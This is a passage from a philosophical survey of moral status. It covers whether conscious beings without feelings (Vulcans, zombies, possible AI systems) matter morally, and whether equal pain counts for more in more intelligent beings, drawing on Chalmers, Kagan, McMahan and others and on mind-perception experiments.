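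Chalmers thinks Radioman does want to turn on radios and has some reason to do it, though not a very good one. In any case, Vulcans are not much like Radioman, because they act for ends they judge important. Smithies anticipates this reply and argues that an unjustified judgement cannot justify an action, while a justified one only passes on the reasons that supported it. Chalmers points out that the same reasoning would threaten every justified belief, including beliefs about mathematics. Philosophers usually answer such regresses by holding that some beliefs need no further support, or that beliefs can support one another, and he sees no reason why beliefs about value could not be justified in the same ways.

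Chalmers's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. A Vulcan doctor who treats a child because the child is in pain has an excellent reason, and a warm feeling would not improve it. But this does not show that Vulcans' lives can go well or badly for them. The child's recovery is good for the child, but less clearly good for the doctor. DeGrazia makes a similar point about imaginary angels who do what is right without feeling anything. He thinks that a being that does not care emotionally whether its aims succeed has nothing at stake.

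Both philosophers also find it hard to say what consciousness contributes. Chalmers grants for the sake of argument that zombies can have desires without feeling, but he thinks such desires are enough for moral status only in a conscious creature. His explanation, which he calls speculative, is that things can be genuinely meaningful only to a conscious being. Smithies thinks this kind of appeal just restates the view it should explain.

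Smithies faces a version of the same question. He says that feelings give reasons because they represent things as attractive or aversive. If representing them that way is enough, an unconscious state that represented something as good might give reasons just as well. If only felt attraction counts, a critic can ask why, and Smithies may have to stop explaining there, much as Chalmers does.

### Wanting without liking

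Some philosophers doubt that a Vulcan could be motivated. Chalmers quotes a lecture in which Kant said that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would know all objects without being moved by any. Chalmers replies that people do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure, and cites evidence from neuroscience.

In a 1996 review of how the brain responds to food reward, Kent Berridge distinguished "wanting", the motivation to get something, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. According to Chalmers, neuroscientists argue that different brain systems produce them and that each can occur without the other. For example, a smoker might crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys.

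If this is right, an animal can pursue a thing without liking it at the time. Chalmers infers that a being with no capacity for feeling could in principle be motivated. The inference is reasonable, but it goes beyond the evidence. Even if the system for wanting can work without the system for liking on one occasion, it may still need that system to develop, and the people and animals that scientists study normally have both.

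The neuroscientific distinction between wanting and liking also does little to show that a Vulcan's aims are desires in the sense that matters to Smithies. A craving without any enjoyment looks much like Radioman's urge, and Smithies could accept the neuroscience as a description of motivation while denying that such motivation gives anyone a reason to act. Chalmers does better to rely on desires that come from judging a goal to be worthwhile. Brain research may explain how such a judgement moves someone to act, but it cannot settle whether success would be good for a being that felt nothing about it.

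### Consciousness that motivates

Luke Roelofs has proposed a position between the two, "motivational sentientism", on which a being has moral status if and only if it has conscious states that can motivate it by giving it reasons to act. Pleasure and pain qualify, and a conscious judgement that something is worth doing may too. Vulcans would therefore probably have moral status. Zombies would not, because they have no conscious states, and neither would the simple blob, because its experience of brightness gives it no reason to do anything.

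Roelofs keeps the most plausible part of the resonance constraint, that a being's good must be able to engage it, without insisting that only feelings can do this. Smithies agrees with Roelofs on much but argues that conscious judgements cannot supply the reasons. If his argument about beliefs fails, as Chalmers's comparison with mathematics suggests it does, the middle position is the more natural one to hold.

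Roelofs says that empathy with a zombie is always a mistake, because zombies claim to feel things they do not feel. Joshua Shepherd, who has written at length on the value of consciousness, answers by imagining a zombie version of a Vulcan, which makes no such claims and asks others only to respect its plans and values. Since empathy with the Vulcan never depended on its feelings, Shepherd can find no good reason to give empathy to the Vulcan and withhold it from its zombie version.

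Chalmers considers motivational sentientism much more tenable than affective sentientism but worries that it still leaves out too many beings. He tests it with "pure thinkers", which have rich conscious thoughts about mathematics or philosophy but no senses, no feelings and no motivation to act. They resemble the "flying man" of the medieval philosopher Avicenna and Descartes's pure intellects. Chalmers thinks that killing one would be a very serious wrong, comparable to killing an ordinary human.

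A defender of Roelofs could reply that thinking is an activity, and that a creature absorbed in a proof presumably wants to continue it. Chalmers concedes that the motivational view may then cover pure thinkers after all. To avoid this reply, he would have to describe a being whose thoughts simply occur, without any wish to think them, and he is unsure whether such a being is possible. A stream of theorems that nobody is trying to prove or cares to finish also seems a much weaker candidate for moral status than a mathematician at work. The intuition about pure thinkers is therefore weaker evidence against Roelofs than the Vulcan cases are against affective sentientism.

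### Partial status and full status

Chalmers tentatively favors the view that any kind of consciousness is necessary and sufficient for partial moral status, and that conscious thought is necessary and sufficient for full moral status. A being has partial status if it matters for its own sake to any extent, and full status if it matters as much as ordinary humans do and in the same way. He calls the view a useful starting point and says that neither half of it is obvious.

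On this view, a creature that could suffer terribly but never had a conscious thought would have only partial moral status, while a Vulcan would have full status without ever suffering. Intelligence alone is not enough for full status, since a zombie could solve any problem a Vulcan could without being conscious. Full status requires some conscious thinking, whether slow or quick.

Newborn babies are a problem for this view. They seem to feel pain, but it is much less certain that they have conscious thoughts. If they have none, they lack full moral status on this view, which most people would refuse to accept. A standard for thought low enough to include newborns would probably include many animals as well. Chalmers recognizes the difficulty about animals and says that full status might require further conditions if they turn out to think consciously. The Vulcan cases suggest that conscious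 thought directed at goals may be one way of coming to matter, but they do not show that beings without it matter less, as his two levels imply.

### Status without consciousness

Intuitions about zombies are less firm in trolley cases. If a trolley will kill either one conscious human or one zombie, Chalmers has a strong judgement that we should save the human, which suggests that consciousness counts for something. He also thinks, with somewhat less confidence, that we should save one human over five zombies. This suggests that zombies at least lack full moral status, but neither judgement shows that they have none. Many environmental philosophers think that a tree matters to some degree for its own sake, and Chalmers remarks that if a tree can have partial status, a zombie presumably can too.

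Shelly Kagan goes further, imagining a scientist who is about to dissect a small robot when its mother rushes up and begs him to stop. Kagan has no doubt that cutting up the child would be wrong, even though neither robot is sentient, because the robots are agents with plans and ambitions for their own lives. Uriah Kriegel objects that Kagan's use of words such as "desperately" and "angry" leads readers to imagine feelings that Kagan has ruled out. The same worry arises about Vulcans, but it is stronger here because it is very hard to picture a machine that pleads for its child as having no inner life.

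Shepherd finds it tempting to give moral status to a zombie that knows what is valuable and makes plans to pursue it. This view doesn't require the zombie to have any welfare, so it challenges Smithies's starting assumption that only beings with welfare matter. Shepherd does not commit to the view, however, and thinks reasonable people could hold any of the main positions. François Kammerer is more sceptical about consciousness and argues that it has no special moral significance in general.

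Andreas Mogensen keeps the link with welfare. He supposes that it is good for a being to get what it wants. He accepts that wanting something, in the sense that matters, involves positive affect towards it, but he argues that affective states can occur without consciousness. If so, some beings with no conscious experience have welfare, although the conditions are demanding and a machine would not meet them just by pursuing a goal. Delon, in *Agential value*, also argues that valence does not require sentience and that unfelt valence can be enough for moral status. These arguments challenge the weakest part of Smithies's explanation. He appeals to states that present things as good or bad, and his explanation works only if such states cannot matter morally unless someone feels them.

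Another argument relies on neither feeling nor a theory of welfare. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from John Rawls's political theory, in which a person counts as a full and equal member of society because of two "moral powers". One is a capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. The other is a capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of what makes one's life worthwhile. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a machine with no experience of any kind could in principle have both.

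The sense of justice looks like the harder one, because Rawls requires citizens to act from the principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think he is concerned about citizens who comply only while it suits them, rather than citizens who lack heartfelt commitment. A machine would answer that concern if it were reliably disposed to keep to the principles even when breaking them would benefit it. People could also test this disposition more thoroughly in a machine than in one another.

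To argue that the machine could have a conception of the good, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar compare it with an artist who lives for her work and does not count her own happiness as part of a successful life. The obvious objection is that a machine without feelings has no good to conceive of, just as a spreadsheet is no better off for showing a profit. They reply that this objection relies on a disputed theory of welfare, such as hedonism, and that Rawls designed his account of persons to be acceptable to people who disagree about such theories. They admit that this reply is not enough on its own.

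The example of the artist probably doesn't help Howells-Whitaker and Lazar either. She may not care about being happy, but she presumably feels something about her paintings, so she is not an example of a life that goes well without feeling. And an account that is neutral about whether welfare requires feeling cannot show that it doesn't. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also say that Rawls did not mean his account to explain the moral standing of animals. At most, they have given citizens who accept Rawls's theory a reason to count such a machine as a person in politics. Whether it would matter for its own sake remains open. They do not believe that any current AI system has the two powers or that future ones will acquire them by accident, and they think that artificial persons, if people ever build them, should have different rights and duties from human persons.

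Kagan thinks that those who exclude unconscious beings from moral concern are in no position to criticize speciesists, since both groups favor their own kind. Lee (2022), in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, replies that the cases differ. Nearly everyone accepts that an octopus or an ostrich can be better or worse off, so a speciesist has to admit that animals have interests and then count those interests for less. No unconscious being clearly has interests. Someone who excludes zombies can say that zombies have no interests to discount, and so does not violate the principle that equal interests count equally. Some philosophers have argued that desire requires consciousness, and some have argued the same of knowledge and of friendship, so a zombie may not be able to have even these goods.

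Lee uses "clearly" to mean that almost everyone agrees, and he says this agreement does not prove that unconscious beings have no interests. He puts the burden of proof on those who would include them, and neither Shepherd nor Howells-Whitaker and Lazar have met it. An affective sentientist accused of prejudice against Vulcans can use the same defence, since it isn't clear that Vulcans have interests either. But the sentientist then has to deny that a Vulcan loses anything when someone kills it halfway through its life's work, and that denial is harder to believe about a conscious being than about a zombie.

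### Machines that might be conscious without feeling

Chalmers expects the dispute over Vulcans to make little difference to how we treat animals. Feeling seems to be among the oldest forms of consciousness in evolution, so an animal that is conscious at all can very probably feel pain. Machines could be different, because engineers have standard methods for building analogues of perception and thought but nothing comparable for feeling. Proposals such as the idea that the reward signal in some learning systems could amount to a feeling are speculative, and researchers agree little about them. Chalmers therefore takes seriously the possibility that conscious machines will arrive before machines that can suffer or enjoy anything.

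Affective sentientists would see such a machine as a tool. They might even recommend building AI systems without feelings, to avoid causing suffering by accident. If Chalmers is right, that safeguard could produce many beings that matter morally but that everyone feels free to use. Those with rich conscious thought might have full moral status. He concludes that people should be extremely cautious about building any system that might be conscious, whether or not it could suffer.

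## Does equal suffering count for more in a more intelligent being?

Suppose a woman and a cow are in pain that is equally intense and will last equally long, and neither will lose anything else because of it. The probability of sentience (p) and the loss of welfare (w) are then the same for both, so in the product p × w × m, only the status multiplier (m) could make the woman's pain count for more.

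Unitarians deny that equal suffering counts for more in a more intelligent being. Singer's slogan is "pain is pain", meaning that a pain is as bad as its intensity and duration make it, whoever feels it. McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, quotes DeGrazia's rhetorical question about how someone's "intelligence, sensitivity, and the like" could be relevant to how much a given amount of pain matters. The unitarian claim is about pains that are equal after accounting for any effect of intelligence on how bad they are. Unitarians do not have to be utilitarians. Someone who thinks it is wrong to harm the innocent, even when the results would be better overall, can be a unitarian by giving innocent animals the same protection.

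On the hierarchical view, the woman's pain counts for more. In the scheme that McMahan takes from Kagan, a person's suffering is multiplied by 1 and the suffering of an animal with half a person's status by 0.5, so suffering that is −10 for the animal counts as −5.

### Kagan's reasons

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan starts from the idea that the features that make a being matter come in degrees. He thinks a being with more of them should count for more, unless something special prevents it. These features include the ability to feel pleasure and pain, and agency, which means having preferences and acting on them. A person has much more agency than a cow, and a cow has more than a fish, so Kagan expects their moral status to differ too. He still thinks that animals count for far more than people usually recognise. He calls our treatment of them "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions",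 and does not offer his view as a defence of farming.

A unitarian can accept that the relevant features come in degrees. Pain does, and an animal that feels more of it already has a stronger claim to relief. But the claim that agency adds weight to pain still needs an explanation. Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, note that the connection looks natural only if agency itself gives a being moral status, and they deny that it does. Even if Kagan is right that it does, agency might only give others a reason to respect a being's choices, without affecting how much its pain matters.

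Kagan's main argument against unitarians is about fairness. Many people think we should give some priority to those who are badly off. Even a mouse whose life is good for a mouse seems to have much less welfare than most humans. If mice and humans have the same status, mice should be among the first we help, and we might have to leave out expensive cheese for them. Kagan finds this absurd and concludes that mice have a lower status.

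Brouwer and van der Deijl reply that priority also depends on how much good the help would do. They compare spending $10 on a mosquito net for a person with spending it on cheese for a mouse. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the net brings 20 units of welfare and the cheese brings 1. Even if each unit counts five times as much for the mouse because it is worse off, the cheese counts for only 5, so the net is still the better use of the money. They add that nobody knows how to improve the lives of mice by much, and that Kagan himself wrote a book defending a very demanding morality.

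Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, is suspicious of the intuition itself. A Chinese emperor would have thought it absurd to give most of what he had to his subjects, but his reaction was no evidence that he owed them nothing. Humans have even more power over animals, which cannot petition or revolt. This weakens an argument that depends on our finding the idea absurd, though it does not prove that we owe anything to mice. Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, argues that Kagan's reasoning, with some changes, would also undermine his own view, and that unitarians could make any reply that he could. The argument from fairness does not apply to a utilitarian who simply adds up welfare, because she gives no special priority to the badly off.

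Kagan thinks that if a human and a mouse have equally painful toothaches, it is more important to relieve the human's. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, agrees but denies that this supports a hierarchy of moral status. A person with toothache can't work or enjoy her friends' company properly, so she has more to lose than the mouse, even though the pain is the same.

Lloyd tries to remove this difference by imagining a human and a dog who each stub a toe. The human was just out strolling. Neither expected the pain, it soon fades, and both forget it at once. Lloyd doesn't think the human's pain matters more than the dog's, and if the dog's were slightly worse, he would relieve the dog first. He allows that a defender of hierarchy could say that status makes a difference only when the harm is serious. A fair test would therefore need severe pain with nothing else at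 stake. Brouwer and van der Deijl come close by imagining a villain who forces us to divide a fixed amount of pain between a human and an animal, both of whom will forget it immediately. They ask why the human's ability to appreciate fine art should matter.

### Beings with no past or future

McMahan agrees with Kagan that there is a hierarchy of moral status but is much less sure that it affects how much suffering counts. He considers beings he calls "unconnected individuals", whose minds are simpler than a cow's. They can feel pleasure and pain but have no memories, desires, intentions, hopes or fears, so nothing in their minds connects them to their own past or future. Some very simple animals may be like this, but his argument requires only that such beings are possible. He sets aside foetuses, which may be unconnected for a while but will later develop these connections.

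McMahan thinks it makes no difference whether an unconnected individual finishes a pleasant experience or vanishes partway through, just as an exactly similar being appears and has the rest of it. He therefore calls unconnected individuals "replaceable", a term he takes from Singer. Such a being has no personal stake in its future and loses nothing by ceasing to exist, so killing it is like preventing another one from coming into existence.

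An unconnected individual's pain still matters, and there is a reason to stop it for the individual's own sake, as there could never be for a plant. McMahan says that such an individual has "moral standing" but lacks "moral status", a term he reserves for individuals who matter in themselves and are not just places where good and bad experiences occur. In the usual, broader sense of the term, an unconnected individual does have moral status.

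McMahan concludes that there are two kinds of reason not to make someone suffer. One comes from the badness of the suffering and depends on how intense it is, how long it lasts and perhaps what it is like. The other comes from the nature of the individual. A person is self-conscious and rational, her mental life is connected over many years, and others owe her respect as well as relief from pain. An individual whose mental life is not connected over time is hardly more than the location of its suffering, so McMahan finds it difficult to see what the second kind of reason could be based on in its case.

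McMahan thinks that the second reason must grow stronger as the suffering gets worse. Suppose instead that being a person always added a fixed amount, say 20, to the badness of suffering. A person's slight headache of −1 would then count as −21, and an agony of −1,000 would count as −1,020. Her status would account for almost all of the headache's badness but very little of the agony's.

One way to give equal suffering more weight in a more intelligent being is to multiply it by a number greater than 1. In McMahan's example, someone can prevent suffering of −100 in an unconnected individual or suffering of −90 in a person, but not both. The unconnected individual has no moral status in his sense, so its suffering stays at −100. If the person's status doubles the strength of the reason to help, her suffering counts as −90 × 2 = −180, and she should get the help. A unitarian would help the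 unconnected individual, because its suffering is worse.

McMahan suspects that adding the two reasons together is more accurate. The result is the same if the reason from status is proportional to the suffering. In the example, the badness of the person's suffering would contribute 90 and her status another 90, which again makes 180.

### A premium or a discount

Kagan's scheme counts an animal's suffering for less than its full badness, while McMahan's counts a person's suffering for more. McMahan thinks his scheme has an advantage, because the reason to prevent an animal's suffering is never weaker than the badness of that suffering warrants. On Kagan's scheme, if an animal's multiplier is 0.5, suffering that is −10 for the animal makes the world worse by only 5. But Kagan says that setting the multiplier for persons at 1 is arbitrary. McMahan recognises that Kagan could avoid fractions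 by giving the lowest beings a multiplier of 1 and persons a multiplier of 2.

Arithmetically, then, the two schemes differ only in their unit. If we halve McMahan's figures, 180 and 100 become 90 and 50, and the person still has the stronger claim by the same ratio. Anyone who halves these figures also has to halve the weight of anything they compare with suffering, even something that has no multiplier, such as keeping a promise. Otherwise, a promise with a weight of 70 would lose to suffering that counts as 100 but beat the same suffering when it counts as 50. Neither scheme establishes how important an unconnected individual's pain is compared with a promise, and the choice of what gets a multiplier of 1 cannot settle it.

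Kagan's multiplier applies to the value of outcomes, while McMahan's applies to the strength of reasons for acting. McMahan also explains where the extra weight comes from. On his account, an animal's pain matters as much as its badness warrants, but a person's pain matters more because there is a further reason to respect her. He therefore has to show that this further reason exists.

The replaceability of unconnected individuals does not show that their pain counts for less than equal pain in a person. Exchanging one such individual for another makes no difference because the same pleasure continues. If the experience is painful, the same pain continues and is just as bad as before. McMahan relies instead on a direct judgement. Even after setting aside any further harm that pain might do to a person, he finds it hard to believe that her pain matters no more than equal pain in an unconnected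 individual. Other people may share this judgement, but severe pain in a being with almost no mind is very difficult to imagine, and anyone who tries may be imagining a fainter pain.

### The pig and the kidney stones

McMahan is more confident that status affects the wrongness of killing. He imagines a 20-year-old who will die unless she gets an organ transplant within twelve hours. The surgeons could take the organ from a young pig that would otherwise live for another ten years, or from a terminally ill man who has a few days left, no friends or relatives, and no important project to finish. The man's organ is slightly more likely to work, but he refuses to give it up.

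McMahan thinks the surgeons should kill the pig, although it would lose far more good life than the man would. He says the best explanation is that the man has a higher moral status. Killing him without his consent would deprive him of a few days and also attack someone who is owed respect because of his nature. The pig also has a claim not to be killed, but a weaker one. An unconnected individual has no such claim, and the only reason to keep it alive is the value of its future experiences.

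The man's refusal complicates the case because a pig cannot refuse. We may be responding partly to the wrong of overriding someone's decision about his own body, and someone could recognise that wrong without thinking that persons rank higher in general. McMahan would probably answer that persons have higher status partly because they can make such decisions. But a reason based on a person's decisions might not make her pain count for more when nobody has overridden them.

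McMahan sees another reason not to draw conclusions about suffering from our views on killing. Most people, like the law, treat the murder of a 50-year-old as no less wrong than the murder of a 30-year-old, even though the younger victim loses much more. But they think it is much less wrong to cause someone intense pain for ten seconds than for twenty hours.

McMahan's best example for the unitarian is his own experience of kidney stones. For much of the time, the pain was so extreme that it seemed to fill his consciousness and drive out all thought. He thinks a dog or a chimpanzee could have an almost identical experience. Suppose a stranger who can relieve either him or the animal tosses a coin, and the animal wins. McMahan thinks the stranger should have helped him. He could complain that fellow persons owe each other some partiality, or that he was missing more because of the pain than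 the animal was. But he doubts he could honestly complain that the stranger had ignored his higher status, since the stranger saw two creatures in roughly equal agony and gave each an equal chance.

Unlike the stubbed toes, this case is severe, and it supports Singer and DeGrazia. McMahan still leans the other way in the end, because he does not think that reasons against killing are fundamentally different from reasons against causing suffering. Suffering is bad in itself, whereas death is bad mainly because it takes away the good life that would have followed. It would be odd if someone's status gave us an extra reason not to deprive him of something good but no extra reason not to inflict something bad on him. One might reply that killing is special because it destroys the individual who has the status. McMahan answers that death can be good for someone whose life would otherwise be full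 of suffering, and that killing him then need not violate his status if he does not object.

The argument is reasonable, but the two examples differ in more than one way. The surgeons in the transplant case must attack someone to get the organ, while the stranger in the kidney-stone case harms nobody and only decides whom to help. The transplant case may therefore show that persons have stronger protection against being harmed by others, which could cover torture as well as killing. That would not mean that their pain is worse than an animal's when both are simply ill.

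Lloyd draws a similar distinction between a hierarchy of value and a hierarchy of rights. He rejects both, but thinks intuition supports the second better. Many people believe it is wrong to kill one healthy human for organs that would save five others, but permissible to kill one rabbit to save five rabbits. A hierarchy of rights can apply to pain too. On one version, it is wrong to inflict a given amount of pain unless doing so produces at least m times as much pleasure, where m rises with the victim's status. To take invented figures, if m were 2 for a dog and 10 for a person, inflicting 5 units of pain on the dog would have to produce at least 10 units of pleasure, and inflicting the same pain on the person at least 50. A unitarian about the badness of pain could therefore still give persons more protection against people who would inflict it.

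McMahan concludes that an animal's suffering matters less than equal suffering in a person, but he finds it hard to believe that it could matter much less. He still thinks that status counts for more in killing than in causing suffering, though he admits that he cannot fully explain why. The transplant and kidney stone examples support a narrower conclusion, that persons have stronger rights against being harmed. They don't settle whether persons' pain is any worse.

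### The problem of human equality

The most serious difficulty for a multiplier based on mental capacities is that humans differ in those capacities too. If moral status rises smoothly with memory, for example, a forgetful person's pain counts slightly less than equal pain in someone with a better memory. Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation. McMahan acknowledges that a fully gradual view conflicts with widely accepted ideals of equality and leaves the problem unsolved.

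He finds gradual views attractive partly because minds develop gradually. Every adult was once a foetus with less mental capacity than a normal adult mammal, and it is hard to believe that someone could have low moral status one week and full status the next. Human evolution was also gradual. These facts make it difficult to draw a line between persons and animals, but without a line it is difficult to explain why all persons are equal.

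The differences are greater when someone has a severe cognitive impairment. Kagan accepts that such a person may have a lower status, but he softens this with what he calls modal personhood, the fact that someone could have been a person in the full sense. A woman who suffered brain damage in a car crash would be an ordinary adult today if the crash hadn't happened, and Kagan thinks this raises her status above that of an animal with the same abilities.

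Lloyd presents a dilemma for anyone who ranks humans above animals. If status depends on actual abilities, some disabled people will have a much lower status than other humans. If it depends on something else, such as what the person might have been, it is hard to see why that should matter so much. His dog Fido might also have become a person, in a world where gene therapy had given dogs advanced minds. Kagan can say that this possibility is too remote to raise Fido's status very much. But the pain the woman feels from a burn now doesn't depend on what her life would have been like without the crash, however close that possibility was.

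Kagan's first answer for normal variation is that the gap between two ordinary adults is so small, compared with the gap between a fly and a person, that we can ignore it in practice. Kagan is largely satisfied with this answer but knows that many people will not be. Ouyang explains that most people think we are equals, not merely that we should treat one another as equals because the differences are too small to bother with. Even a tiny difference could also be decisive if someone acted on it. If two patients were in equal pain and there was only one dose of painkiller, a patient with a multiplier of 1 would get it over a patient with a multiplier of 0.999.

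### A few wide levels

Kagan's other answer is to replace the continuous scale with a few broad levels. Everyone at the same level has the same status, so small differences in ability don't matter. He suggests that there might be about half a dozen levels. In his tentative illustration, persons are at the top, followed by animals such as great apes, dolphins and squid. Next are dogs, pigs and parrots, then rabbits and cows, then fish, reptiles and most birds, with insects and spiders at the bottom.

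Kagan justifies the steps by what he calls practical realism, the idea that we should choose moral rules to suit people as they are. People know little about the minds of individual animals and would make many mistakes if they had to place each one on a fine scale, so they would do better to go by species in most cases and make exceptions only when the evidence is obvious. For example, if a miracle vitamin made a golden retriever able to write poetry and discuss its summer plans, the dog should have the status of a person. Kagan compares going by species with following a rule against harming the innocent, which he thinks can be the best rule even if breaking it would occasionally do more good.

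Practical realism gives ordinary adults equal status, and Kagan can call that equality genuine because, on this approach, the best rules determine what people owe one another. But this equality depends on our ignorance. If an easy, reliable test could rank people by the relevant abilities, one of the main reasons for giving them equal status would disappear. Kagan concedes that there could be more levels of status if people were better judges of minds, though he thinks ordinary adults are extremely unlikely ever to occupy more than one. Most people who believe in human equality don't think it depends on the lack of such a test.

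Kagan admits that the best rules might turn out to be unitarian, but he thinks people can manage at least a few distinctions. He has not shown from any deeper moral theory that the best rules would be hierarchical, so his appeal to practical realism comes after his case for hierarchy and cannot replace it.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* makes a more general objection to steps. If a being needs a score of 5 on some scale of mental ability to have the status of a person, we can always ask why 5 is enough and a slightly lower score is not. Philosophers often reply that the boundary is vague rather than arbitrary, like the boundary between short and tall people. But a vague zone also has edges, and it is no easier to say why it should begin at one point and not slightly lower. A law of nature explains why water freezes at a particular temperature, and a pass mark explains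 why a student failed an exam, but nothing similar explains why a little more reasoning ability should greatly raise moral status.

The paper leaves open whether there are thresholds, but argues that crossing one can make only a moderate difference in status, so any large difference has to come mainly from the distance between two beings. In its example, the threshold is at 5, a dolphin scores 4, a three-year-old child scores 6 and an unimpaired adult scores 10. The child is just above the threshold and the dolphin just below it, so the child's interests can count for only a little more than the dolphin's. If the adult and the child are equals, the adult's interests can also count for only a little more than the dolphin's. The paper concludes that we cannot hold both that all persons are equal and that they are greatly superior to all animals, and that we should give up the second claim.

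The paper holds that practical realism does not escape the objection, because Kagan's levels need thresholds too. Kagan could reply that we sometimes need a line even if its position is arbitrary, as with the voting age. This justifies having a line, but not a large gap between the levels on either side. If people are as bad at judging minds as he says, they will put some animals on the wrong level, and these mistakes will do more harm when the levels are far apart. His own premises therefore support small steps, at least between neighbouring levels.

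Small steps would fit McMahan's belief that animal suffering cannot matter much less than human suffering, at least for apes and dolphins. They would still let a mouse's suffering count for much less, because a mouse is much further from the line. But that would require a positive reason to think that a simpler mind makes equal pain matter less, and Kagan and McMahan have only limited success in finding one.

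### Does sentience vary too?

Unitarians also face a question about variation. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane believes that all sentient animals have equal moral worth. He rejects moral agency as the basis of status because people have it to different degrees. In *Problems with Sentientist Politics*, Valadez replies that sentience varies at least as much, and asks why that variation doesn't imply different levels of status if variation in agency does. Dolphins and apes keep track of complicated social relationships, while chuckwalla lizards mostly ignore one another except to mate. In one experiment, a dolphin called Natua had to tell high sounds from low ones to get food. When the sounds became hard to distinguish, he used a button to skip to the next trial, which suggests he was aware of his uncertainty.

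Cochrane answers that a being either has interests or does not, so having them cannot come in degrees. Valadez, following the philosopher Federico Zuolo, compares this with money. A person either has some money or has none, but some people have more than others. Valadez is right that a yes-or-no property does not guarantee equal status, but Singer and DeGrazia don't need it to. They claim that equal pains matter equally, and they can agree that some animals have stronger or more varied interests than others.

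The principle of equal consideration requires equal weight only for equal interests, but much of Valadez's case concerns unequal ones. A ball python can go months without food, while a silverback gorilla has to eat for hours every day, so missing a week's meals would be much worse for the gorilla. Valadez thinks equal consideration is no longer egalitarian once it takes such facts into account, because it will regularly favour animals with more complex minds.

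Valadez's example of a starving family causes more trouble for Cochrane. The parents and their young children have been lost in the wilderness for a week and can find only fish to eat. Cochrane would let them eat the fish because fish have a weaker interest in staying alive. Valadez objects that Cochrane also gives fish the same moral worth as humans and says that nobody may treat a sentient being as a thing for others to use. This is a problem for someone who believes in equal rights to life, but not for the view that equal pains matter equally, since that view does not imply that all sentient beings have an equal right not to be killed.

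Valadez proposes four levels of status, with humans first, followed by "animal persons" such as chimpanzees and bottlenose dolphins, "animal selves" such as dogs and pigs, and simple sentient animals such as crabs and sardines. Those at the top get more protection because they can be harmed in more ways, lose more by dying, and need more care to develop. He does not say that they have greater value. People with severe cognitive disabilities keep their high status because they need at least as much care as anyone else.

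These levels might be useful for dividing up money or drafting laws, which is mainly what Valadez wants them for, but they give no reason to treat equal pains unequally. He bases them on the principle that causing less harm is better, which a unitarian already accepts. If captivity would traumatise a chimpanzee but not a frog, the chimpanzee has the stronger claim to freedom because it would suffer more. But if both have a crushed toe that hurts equally and will heal without lasting effects, the chimpanzee's vulnerability to trauma is irrelevant, and treating the chimpanzee first would not prevent any more harm than treating the frog first.

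## Why do people think that intelligence matters?

Kagan and McMahan both rely partly on the intuition that a person's pain counts for more than equal pain in an animal. Psychologists have studied where intuitions like this come from, usually by asking people which of two beings they would save, harm or eat. Their results are relevant to the dispute because an intuition is weaker evidence if people have it mainly when it suits them.

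### Experience and agency

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked website visitors to compare 13 characters in pairs. The characters included a frog, a dog, a baby, several adults, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey asked about one capacity, such as the ability to feel pain, or one personal judgement, such as which character the respondent liked more. In total, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

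Two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variation in the ratings. Gray and colleagues called them "experience", which included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and "agency", which included self-control, memory, planning and thought. Respondents gave God a lot of agency but little experience.

The two dimensions predicted different moral judgements. When respondents chose which of two characters deserved more punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and weakly with experience (0.22). When they chose which character it would be more painful for them to harm, the correlations were 0.26 for agency and 0.85 for experience. Both dimensions correlated with wanting to save a character from destruction.

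This seems to support Bentham, since people apparently look to feeling when they decide whom it is bad to hurt and to thinking when they decide whom to blame. But the correlations cover only 13 characters, so one or two unusual ones, such as God, could change them a lot. The question about harm also asked how painful the respondent would find it to harm a character, and a person might find it more painful to hit a puppy than a stranger without thinking that the puppy has the stronger moral claim. The dimensions also don't cleanly measure sentience and intelligence. Gray, Gray and Wegner's *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) shows that thought was almost as closely tied to experience (0.68) as to agency (0.73). It also reports that 70% of the respondents were Christian and 78% were white.

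### Monkeys and aliens

*The Two Sources of Moral Standing* (Sytsma and Machery, 2012) argues that people use both experience and agency to decide who has moral standing. *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology* (Theriault and Young, 2014) describes Sytsma and Machery's experiments. They first asked people whether scientists could perform lethal experiments on monkeys. The monkeys' capacity for experience affected people's answers, but their agency did not. Sytsma and Machery then asked about experiments on a newly discovered alien race. People objected more if the aliens had agency, and the aliens' capacity for experience made no difference. In a follow-up about a single alien, agency mattered again and experience had a small effect.

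Sytsma and Machery suggest that philosophers disagree because utilitarians have built their theories on one of the two cues and Kantians on the other. The experiments make this plausible, but they show only that ordinary people respond to both cues, not that Bentham or Kant arrived at their theories by relying on those cues.

It is also unclear why agency should matter for aliens but not for monkeys. Theriault and Young suggest that agency may lead us to take a rational being's goals seriously. If a rational adult complains of mistreatment, we should either address the complaint or justify ignoring it, whereas we can overrule a child who says that having to eat broccoli is mistreatment. Unlike a monkey, an intelligent alien could presumably object to the experiment, but that is a reason to respect its choices, not to give its pain more weight. The experiments were also lethal, so some participants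 may have thought that a being with plans had more to lose by dying.

### What people do with facts about pigs

In *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) tested whether people ignore an animal's intelligence when they eat that animal. They first asked 59 Americans to imagine that scientists had discovered a species called "trablans" on another planet. Half read that trablans used tools and could learn simple rules, and half read that they could do neither. In the scenario, a scientist then proposed eating trablans to make the expedition's supplies last longer. Of those who read about intelligent trablans, 93.5% voted against hunting them, compared with 60.7% of the others. The descriptions did not mention pain, so some participants may have assumed that more intelligent trablans would also suffer more.

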